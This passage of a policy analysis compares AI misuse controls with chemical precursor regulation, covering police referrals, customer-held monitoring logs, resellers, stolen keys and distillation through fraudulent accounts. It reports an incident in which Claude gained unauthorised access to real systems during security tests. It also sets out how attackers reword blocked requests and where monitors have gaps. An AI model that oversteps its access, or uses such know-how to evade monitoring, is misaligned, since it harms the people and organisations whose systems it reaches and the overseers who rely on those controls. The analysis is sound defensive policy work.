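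Two other laws come closer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear when a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. That duty is easier to apply than a general duty to report suspicious users would be, because it concerns particular material rather than a guess about what someone plans to do.

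### What providers say about the police

AI companies have no general duty to report suspicious use, so they set their own rules. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that it may contact the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

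In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over violent content and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI later loosened its criteria for referrals. An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, and it is much easier to see which flag mattered afterwards. Still, OpenAI had considered the user dangerous enough to ban, and the police could have compared its concerns with anything they already knew about the user.

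Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a hacking campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Notifying the organisations was especially useful because they could secure their systems even if nobody caught the attackers.

### Privacy and over-reporting

The privacy objection to reporting is stronger for AI than for chemicals. A report about a solvent order reveals a business transaction, whereas a report about a chatbot conversation might reveal an illness, a family dispute or a violent thought the user would never act on. People who fear a visit from the police may stop asking for help, including those who need it most.

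Providers can reduce this harm by describing the concern to the police but withholding the full conversation until they receive a legal order, except in an emergency. They can also tell users in advance what might lead to a referral. These measures don't remove the objection, because an innocent person's name would still reach the police.

Companies may also report too much if they fear punishment for missing a case. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up individually. Unclear rules make this worse. Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, wrote that the drug industry still complained about unclear reporting rules after the Masters ruling. Hull had worked on Masters' side of the case, but the complaint is reasonable because "unusual" can mean many things.

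Regulators could punish companies that ignore flags and be more forgiving of those that investigate properly but reach the wrong conclusion. Masters lost its registration mainly for ignoring flags. Regulators could also publish examples of cases that do and don't need a report, which would help smaller companies that can't afford many lawyers.

The evidence required should also depend on what the report will lead to. A weak suspicion is enough to have an employee look at an account. Giving someone's name to the police should normally require human review and credible evidence of a serious threat. The threat shouldn't always have to be imminent, because a person who spends months developing a weapon may not pose an imminent threat until the work is nearly finished.

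## Monitoring enterprise customers who hold their own records

A provider can investigate a pattern of misuse only if somebody has kept the requests. Many large business customers, especially in banking, health and law, don't want the provider to keep them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system in which the customer can store the records while software searches them for signs of misuse.

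### Why the provider wants records and the customer doesn't

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An ordinary IT worker might ask any one of these questions, but together they could point to an attack.

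Repetition can also reveal misuse. Some attackers reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Hundreds of similar blocked requests are strong evidence of bad intent, even though each is weak evidence alone. AI agents make stored records even more useful. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

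Customers still have good reasons to object to storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. Some firms must also follow rules on who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

A provider can't fully control what happens to stored data. In 2025, The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright, and the court told the company to keep conversations that it would otherwise have erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

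### What zero data retention leaves in place

OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI says that zero data retention (ZDR) keeps customer content out of the logs and stops the Responses API from storing answers. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use ZDR, and they become responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

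Several things survive ZDR:

- **Real-time checks.** Classifiers can still block an answer.
- **Classifier results.** Anthropic keeps these to enforce its usage policy. It could therefore know that an account had triggered a classifier 40 times without being able to read any of the 40 requests.
- **Legally required reports.** OpenAI keeps images flagged as potential child sexual abuse material so that a person can review and report them.
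- **Some temporary or optional storage.** OpenAI can hold encrypted data on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. Some features, including file storage and fine-tuning, are not eligible for ZDR at all.

Anthropic's ZDR agreements also allow it to store content when necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse, so retention is not strictly zero. In practice, ZDR mostly removes the text that an investigator would want to read. The provider may therefore know that something worrying happened but not exactly what.

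### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up in any workspace where staff could use the new models. Anthropic could also keep flagged content for up to two years, and reviewers it approved could read that content through a logged process.

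Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models and didn't want to expose its private test questions. Anthropic had written in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but that it was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI didn't follow. On 19 August, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

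Commercial pressure probably contributed to Anthropic's change. The company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. But Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, which must have taken longer than 13 days, so it can't simply have been a reply to OpenAI. Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks helped define the requirements. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the participating customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, so the design may suit a big bank better than a small firm.

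Anthropic intended its temporary ZDR option for eligible customers to last only until EFS was ready. The option first covered Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later Fable 5.2, but none of the Mythos models. Anthropic limits this arrangement to customers' internal business applications, although some products built on Claude can offer it to their own business customers. The temporary option is hard to reconcile with the August risk report. If stored records are essential, Anthropic left a gap in its monitoring of these customers for nearly three months. It may have judged that established companies posed little risk. That is plausible, but it would mean the June rule was broader than necessary.

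#### The rollouts in late 2026

OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. By early November, OpenAI's API documentation listed ZDR with PSP as an option and referred customers to an appendix of the technical white paper that OpenAI had promised for September.

EFS entered public beta in late November, Kovacs (2026) reported on the 24th in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Customers can use it through Anthropic's developer platform, two Amazon services and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's platform to follow. Anthropic's September plan included Claude Enterprise, the version for a company's staff, but Pogorelec's list of supported products doesn't. Neither company seems to have opened its system to every eligible customer by early December.

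### What happens to a flag

The table compares EFS, when all its privacy options are switched on, to PSP for a ZDR customer. The details come from the two companies, Pogorelec and Convective.

| Question | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the records? | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer | With customer-managed keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the records using its own key alone |
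| What does the detector read? | A rolling window of traffic | Conversations that a classifier refers, plus a sample of others |
| What comes out? | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or answers | A full alert for the customer, and only a category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who reviews a flag? | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to act on the signal |
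| Who can suspend access? | Anthropic or the customer | OpenAI or the customer |

Suppose a bank employee spends three weeks asking questions that together look like preparation for an attack on a supplier. Under EFS, the monitoring software reads the stored conversations, connects the questions and creates a Safety Case. The bank's security team can feed the case into its existing alert software, then look up the conversations in the bank's own storage. Under PSP, the bank gets a similar alert, but OpenAI is also notified, for instance, that the bank's account has produced a severe cybersecurity flag.

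Anthropic has said that flags go directly to the customer, but its announcement doesn't explain whether Anthropic also receives a copy. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment, so Anthropic may learn even less about those customers.

#### Sampling and time limits

Storing only a sample of requests could seriously limit PSP. Suppose OpenAI stores one ordinary request in 20, chosen at random, and an attacker's project consists of 20 requests that all look harmless. The detector needs at least two of them to find any connection, and the chance that it has them is only about 26 per cent. If OpenAI stored one request in five, the chance would rise to 93 per cent, but the customer would have to store four times as much sensitive material from ordinary conversations. These rates are invented, and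 OpenAI may choose its sample more cleverly, but an outside expert would still need to know the sampling rate to judge the system.

Time limits matter too, since a slow project can outlast the records. PSP's records expire after 30 days, and customers aren't allowed to delete them sooner. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long its rolling window lasts.

#### Who reads the content

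Both companies promise that their employees can't read the stored conversations, but their software still has to decrypt and read them. Customers must trust that the software does only what the company describes. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that PSP is feasible because security companies have long worked with signals derived from data. He considers verification the hard part, and said that ZDR shifts the work of investigation to the customer without removing it.

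That burden will vary by customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and must find staff to review the alerts. A large bank already has a team for this, but a start-up with five engineers may have nobody.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could replace some of this trust with a technical check. It runs software in a protected part of a computer's hardware, where even the people who operate the machine shouldn't be able to read the data. A monitoring system could use it as follows:

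1. The provider loads its misuse detector into the protected area.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying the exact software it has loaded. This is called remote attestation.
3. The customer's system compares the statement with a version of the detector that the customer has approved, and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The detector reads the records and sends out only a limited signal, such as a category and severity.

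The model itself could run in the same way. This would close a gap left by customer storage, which is that a prompt still has to reach the provider's computers before the model can answer it.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy infrastructure team at OpenAI, argued for this general approach in a 2026 talk. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali said that these technologies can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that customers or auditors can check them. Tetali also listed unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

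Providers need to change their classifiers as attackers adapt, but every change produces a different attestation, which each customer would have to approve. Attestation also only identifies the software, so somebody has to inspect the code to establish that it works well and that its output is as limited as the provider claims. Showing the code to every customer could help a dishonest one learn what the detector misses, so an independent auditor would be a better choice. The auditor could also approve each new version on behalf of all the customers.

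Appeals are harder because the provider's engineers can't look at the flagged conversation to see whether the detector made a mistake. They would have to rely on whatever the customer chose to show them. A customer could also stop the monitoring by withholding its key, so the provider would need to allow access to the model only when the detector can run.

### When the customer is the misuser

Alerting the customer works well if, for example, someone in a bank's marketing department misuses the model and the security team investigates. It also works if an outsider has stolen an employee's login, because the bank is then a victim and wants to know.

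Alerting the customer works much less well if the misuser is on the security team. Security staff have the best excuse for asking about attacks, and they may be the people who read the alerts. If the whole company is dishonest, an alert sent only to the customer is worse than useless, because the misuser learns from it that the monitoring has flagged something.

Anthropic can fairly reply that large companies have long monitored their own employees. A bank also has internal auditors and government examiners, and it could lose far more from hiding a crime than from dismissing the person responsible. Dishonest companies would first have to qualify for EFS or ZDR, which both providers offer only to eligible customers. This reply is strong for a major bank but weaker for a small software company that few outsiders supervise. Even an honest company may prefer to dismiss an employee and tell nobody.

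Providers also keep some powers. Anthropic can enforce its rules against customers on the interim ZDR arrangement and can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each PSP alert, so it knows about an alert even if the customer ignores it. As the two companies have described their designs, PSP is better at keeping customers from hiding alerts.

But OpenAI may need to know more than the category and severity. A bank that pays experts to attack its own systems could produce the same severe cybersecurity signal as a criminal group. OpenAI can ask for an explanation, and the customer may choose to share the conversations. An honest customer has some reason to share them, since it could otherwise lose access, but a dishonest one could invent a plausible story and cite confidentiality to withhold the records.

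For these cases, OpenAI reserves the right to deny a particular customer ZDR for a model. It describes two alternatives. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted records on its own systems but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

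Safety Retention deals directly with the dishonest customer, but OpenAI promises written notice before retention begins. An honest firm needs this notice because it may have made promises about data to its own customers, but a dishonest firm could use the time to stop its misuse or move to another provider. OpenAI could reduce this problem by agreeing with customers in the original contract that retention may begin immediately after a sufficiently severe signal.

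Both providers could also require each customer to name two alert recipients in separate departments, such as security and internal audit. The customer could then tell the provider who closed each case and briefly explain why, without revealing any prompts. This would make it harder for a single dishonest employee to hide an alert, although a dishonest company could still lie.

### What a chemical distributor must show an inspector

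American law also leaves sales records for listed chemicals with the distributor, which usually keeps them at its own premises, and the government doesn't need a copy of each one. Letting enterprise customers store their own records is therefore a reasonable starting point for AI.

The distributor, however, must let DEA inspect its records and must report suspicious orders. These duties give DEA a way to find out if the distributor itself is dishonest or careless. EFS and PSP don't create equivalent duties. The bank in the earlier example receives an alert about its own employee, but neither system gives an outside inspector the right to check what the bank did next.

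AI conversations are more private than chemical sales records, so it would be a mistake to keep them all for the two years that chemical law requires. A better rule would let ordinary conversations expire after 30 days but require the customer to keep flagged ones, and its decisions about them, for longer. An independent auditor could then examine a sample of the flagged cases at the customer's offices. For banks, existing government examiners might be able to do this work, since they already have staff who are allowed to see confidential records.

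## Resellers, cloud platforms and misused accounts

A bank that stores its own records still deals with the AI provider directly. Many other users reach a model through a chain of companies, and the provider may never learn who they are. Some people get in through routes such as stolen logins, false accounts and unauthorised resellers.

### From the developer to the end user

Suppose a solicitor uses a tool that reviews contracts. A small software company makes the tool and buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that sells models from several developers. Three companies handle each request, and each knows something different.

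| Company | What it usually knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | The model's abilities and the ways people have misused it | Who the solicitor is |
| Amazon, the cloud platform | The software company's payment details and total usage | Who uses the tool, and for what kind of work |
| The software company | The solicitor's account, employer and normal work | Whether the solicitor also misuses other products |

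Information about the user is lost on the way to the developer. The software company may know that the solicitor works for a small firm in Leeds, but Amazon sees only the software company's account. Anthropic may see even less if Amazon runs the safeguards and keeps the data. Information about the model is also lost on the way to the software company, which may have read little more than the price list and the terms of use.

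Some requests also pass through an aggregator, a service that gives customers a single connection to many developers' models. This is convenient for honest customers, but it can hide where a request came from. US agencies have accused Chinese companies of using clouds and aggregators partly to obscure data about users, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

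### Two rules on passing access along

Anthropic lets other companies supply its Covered Models under certain conditions. Its policies "follow the model" onto those companies' platforms, so a customer can't avoid the retention rule or automated safety review by buying from a different seller.

OpenAI mostly forbids approved companies from passing on access to Daybreak. They may not resell it, use it in products for outsiders, or relay other people's requests to it. A company that also serves the public through the API may turn Daybreak on only in projects for internal work. Requests to the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model must also come from an internet address on an approved list.

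The difference makes sense given who each product is for. Anthropic sells Fable to the general public, so banning resale would remove much of its market. Daybreak reduces refusals for organisations that OpenAI has vetted, and the vetting would achieve little if those organisations could pass their access on to others. Anthropic is similarly strict with Mythos.

Both companies still use some intermediaries. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security work for outside customers, and it offers some Daybreak models through Bedrock. Anthropic lets the companies behind certain products built on Claude extend zero data retention (ZDR) to their own business customers. In these cases the developer has to trust another company to apply part of the developer's rule.

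A contract term also works only on customers who intend to follow it. The list of approved addresses is stronger because it can block a request from someone who has stolen a customer's key.

### Stolen keys and sessions

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends to prove who is paying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain.

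Checking the customer's identity could not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a genuine company. A check on the device or location would have been useful, or an alarm when the account's work suddenly changed. Anthropic disrupted the operation only after criminals had used the company's key for three weeks.

Thieves have also targeted ordinary users. In 2026, malware on people's computers stole the small files that kept their browsers logged in to Claude. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* points out that a thief with such a file can get into the account without the password or two-factor authentication. The hardware key that OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak accounts would therefore do more to protect the login than to protect a session that is already open.

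In the case of hijacked Claude accounts, there is evidence that a control worked, though late. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It has not disclosed how many accounts were affected, according to Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* (2026). Signing a user out does not remove the malware, so ThaiCERT warns in *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* that the theft can happen again.

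A business customer may be the best judge of whether an unusual session belongs to one of its staff. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards check for signs of stolen credentials, among other things, and Anthropic sends those alerts to the customer.

### False accounts and unauthorised resellers

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers provide access anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes services that spread traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts on the company's API and on cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

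US agencies call such services "transfer stations". They sell access at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some companies have also pooled premium subscriptions among many users.

Terms banning resale didn't stop these businesses, and identity checks let in thousands of false accounts. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It doesn't say how many false accounts the new checks have blocked, so it is hard to tell whether they work.

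Location checks are also of limited use when a reseller stands between the user and the provider. Even an accurate location doesn't establish a user's nationality, so these checks alone could not have enforced the US government's June directive against foreign users.

Many people who buy from a reseller may have no harmful purpose. The network with 20,000 accounts mixed its suspicious traffic with unrelated customers' requests, some of which probably came from programmers who couldn't buy Claude where they live. Closing the network is still justified, because Anthropic can't identify the dangerous users and restrict only them.

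### Distillation across many accounts

Some of the largest known cases of AI diversion involve distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude, and argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That is plausible, although Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object.

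In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers.

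Volume limits on individual accounts would have done little. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit low enough to catch the average account would annoy many honest customers.

Linking the accounts was more effective, but it came too late to prevent most of the activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic traced each campaign to a laboratory using internet addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but by the time of Anthropic's report the campaign had produced 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

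#### The US advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also say this extraction is the core of the companies' development strategy.

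The advisory accuses Moonshot of using Fable 5, which was already a Covered Model. Anthropic's September threat report also mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. Applying the same policies on every platform therefore didn't prevent distillation, though the stored records may have made it easier to detect.

The agencies recommend comparing an account's usage with what it pays, and flagging new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of the model's reasoning. Secrecy makes the measure harder to evade, but it is unfair to a customer who might be innocent. A company that tests thousands of similar engineering designs could look like a distiller, and would have no reason to appeal if it didn't know its answers had got worse. Blocking the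 account, or at least telling the customer that a restriction applies, would be fairer.

#### China's response

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused the US of double standards and of protecting a monopoly, and objected to American companies' "broad geographic restrictions". It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

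The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the agencies accept, but its reply doesn't address the allegation that companies used thousands of false accounts. SecureWorld notes that the advisory gives no direct evidence for its claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The evidence of large-scale account fraud comes mostly from the companies whose models were targeted, but it is much stronger than the evidence of state involvement.

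### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, and limited it to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. A handful of people in a private online forum got access that same day, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Leaked information also helped them work out where to find the model.

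Nobody has reported that the group used Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. Its September threat report, which covers this period, also found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos.

The contractor's employee was presumably genuine, so an ordinary identity check would have found nothing wrong. The controls failed to limit what the employee's credentials could reach and who else could use them. Requiring separate permission for each model might have kept the group out, and a device check might have revealed that other people were using the credentials. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, and Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring hadn't caught the problem.

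*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. To take an invented example, if each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent with 200 people and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. A developer should therefore count people as well as companies when it decides how widely to offer a restricted model.

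Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That doesn't follow, since the forum had a member with inside access.

### Who should be responsible

There is a reasonable case for making each company in the chain responsible:

- **The developer** understands the model best and can compare misuse across many customers. It can also refuse to supply a platform that ignores its rules.
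- **The cloud platform** knows who pays and can link accounts that share payment details. If it sells several developers' models, it may notice a banned customer switching from one to another.
- **The application company** is closest to the users and can ask them what they are doing. It may also be very small, or dishonest.

The main argument for shared duties is that no one company has enough information to do the whole job. The September advisory makes a similar point about distillation and calls for model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share information. SecureWorld objects that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. These gaps matter because the companies compete and hold confidential information about their customers.

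Shared duties can also duplicate work. The solicitor might have to prove their identity to three companies, each of which would then hold a copy of their passport. This would add cost and put the solicitor's privacy at greater risk without making the check much better.

The opposite danger is that each company assumes another has made the check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related failure, though it involved the model's own conduct rather than misuse by a customer. In four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but the partner's test environments were connected by mistake. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. It isn't clear whether either organisation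 was relying on the other to test the connection, but making one of them responsible for testing it might have prevented the incidents.

The best answer to both problems is a written agreement that assigns each check to one company. In the solicitor's case, the software company could identify its users, Amazon could link suspicious accounts, and Anthropic could set the rules and look for misuse across customers. Each would pass on the results the others need, but not the underlying documents. Anthropic should still test a sample of those results, to avoid repeating Taminco's mistake with its Mexican agent.

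For the most dangerous models, the developer should also have to confirm, before allowing access, that someone has done every check. This would be hard to enforce through contracts alone, since a developer that depends on a large cloud company for sales may not want to confront that company. Lawmakers could instead place some duties directly on the platforms, as the EU does with online marketplaces where traders sell explosives precursors.

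## Where chemicals were still diverted, and what the controls achieved

Since 1989, researchers have been able to measure whether American chemical controls, and later ones elsewhere, reduce the supply of illegal drugs. Some controls caused severe shortages, but most of the shortages ended within a few years, some within months. Many other controls had no measurable effect on drug use.

For the latest systematic review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray found 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective. A 2011 review by McKetin and colleagues covered only ten studies, all on methamphetamine controls in North America. The newer review adds studies of heroin and cocaine, and studies from Australia and the Czech Republic, but 23 of its 26 studies concern methamphetamine and 20 come from the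 United States. No study of fentanyl met its criteria.

### American suppliers in the 1990s

The 1989 federal rules covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as tablets, so illegal producers turned to tablets. In August 1995, the government extended the rules to tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine, and in October 1996 to products that combined ephedrine with another medicine. A year later it added pseudoephedrine products, except those in blister packs and other small packages.

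Cunningham and Liu tested these controls in a series of studies that Giommoni (2024) reviews in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*. They modelled the trend and seasonal swings in monthly methamphetamine-related hospital admissions, then tested whether the level changed when a control took effect. In California, admissions fell by 35 per cent after the 1989 control, 48 per cent after the 1995 control and 53 per cent after the 1997 control. The 1996 control had no measurable effect, perhaps because large producers made little use of the products it covered.

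Admissions can fall for many reasons, and this first study had no comparison series. Cunningham and Liu later compared arrests for methamphetamine in California with arrests for other drugs. Methamphetamine arrests fell by 51 per cent after the 1995 controls and by 60 per cent after the 1997 controls, while arrests for heroin, cocaine and marijuana didn't change. A general cut in policing would probably have reduced arrests for all four drugs.

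The 1989 result is less certain. In their editorial *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) point out that emergency-room reports involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana also fell sharply around then, when the American and Colombian governments were attacking the cocaine trade. The 1989 Act also covered chemicals used to make heroin and cocaine, so it might explain part of the fall for those two drugs, but it can't explain the fall for marijuana, which needs no precursors.

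#### The 1995 shortage

The best evidence of a large effect comes from mid-1995, when the US government shut down a company that was diverting precursors to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects of the shutdown in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
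| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

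Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The August 1995 control took effect soon after the shutdown, so Cunningham and Liu were partly measuring the same shortage. Giommoni and colleagues count the shutdown and the control as two effective interventions, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

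Reuter and Caulkins had found no price increase for 1995 in a national series. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dobkin and Nicosia, because the price spike lasted less than four months and was centred on California, so it could disappear in a national average.

Supply returned by several routes. Traffickers began to use substitute precursors and diverted shipments from other distributors at home and abroad, according to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of DEA's account. The market recovered faster in the Southwest, probably because producers there could more easily get precursors from Mexico.

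#### The value of a temporary shortage

Reuter and Caulkins argue that researchers should add up the harm avoided over the whole shortage instead of reporting only the largest drop. Suppose a state normally has 100 methamphetamine admissions a month, a control halves that number at once, and admissions then return steadily to normal over 18 months. The state would avoid about 450 admissions, a quarter of the 1,800 it would have had. That is a large benefit, but much smaller than a reader would assume from the statement that admissions fell by half.

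Lawful businesses must still bear the cost of keeping records and checking customers in the nineteenth month, when the benefit has gone. Reuter and Caulkins therefore suggest that a control could pass a cost-benefit test in its first year and fail it in the long run. But removing an old control might let traffickers return to a source they had abandoned, which makes the calculation harder.

### Shop limits and small laboratories

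Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of the cold medicines that many small laboratories were using to make methamphetamine. Federal limits followed in 2006.

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared the change in each state after its law took effect with the change over the same months in states that didn't yet have one. National events would affect both groups, so this comparison isolates the effect of the laws better than a simple before-and-after study.

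The number of laboratories that police discovered fell by 36 per cent, from an average of about 14 per state each month to about nine. It showed no sign of recovering in the first year. The fall was 32 per cent for the smallest laboratories, 54 per cent for slightly larger ones and an estimated 22 per cent for the largest, though the last figure could have been due to chance. Dobkin and colleagues calculated that a state's total production capacity fell by about 26 per cent.

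Drug use apparently didn't fall. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines stayed almost the same, and the estimate was precise enough to make a change of more than 10 per cent unlikely. Hospital tests and arrests showed no clear change either, though those estimates were less precise. Methamphetamine cost about $49 a gram before the laws, and the estimated effect on its price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89. Purity may have increased slightly.

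#### Why fewer laboratories didn't mean less drug use

The DEA estimated that small domestic laboratories, those with a capacity below ten pounds, supplied about 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. If those laboratories lost 26 per cent of their output, the total supply would fall by only about 9 per cent. Other producers could replace the loss by increasing their output by about 14 per cent.

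Mexican producers seem to have done this. *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023) found that the American controls caused suppliers to switch to methamphetamine made in Mexico. According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary of the results, the controls more than doubled the cost of production in the United States. The imported share rose from about 60 per cent to 75–85 per cent in the areas closest to the border, and from 40 per cent to 60–75 per cent in the areas farthest away. These imports prevented 62–83 per cent of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused.

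The count of laboratories also measures production imperfectly, because it includes only those that police find. If officers spend less time searching, the count falls even when production doesn't. Dobkin and colleagues had to assume that the laws didn't greatly change a laboratory's chance of discovery.

The shop limits still did some good. Making methamphetamine is dangerous and leaves toxic waste, so a neighbourhood benefits when a laboratory closes, even if its residents use as much of the drug as before.

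### Group purchases and electronic tracking

According to GAO, methamphetamine laboratory incidents declined nationally through 2007, then rose again as producers changed how they obtained pseudoephedrine and how they made the drug. (An incident can be a working laboratory or just a dump of chemicals and equipment.) Producers turned to group purchasing, which officials call "smurfing". An organiser recruits people who each buy up to the legal limit at several shops, then combines their purchases.

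Several states responded by connecting shops to an electronic system that checks a buyer's earlier purchases before each sale. The system can stop a person who tries to exceed the limit by visiting many shops, but it cannot stop a group whose members each buy a lawful amount. Twenty people who stay within the federal limit of nine grams in 30 days can together buy 180 grams without a violation on any of their records.

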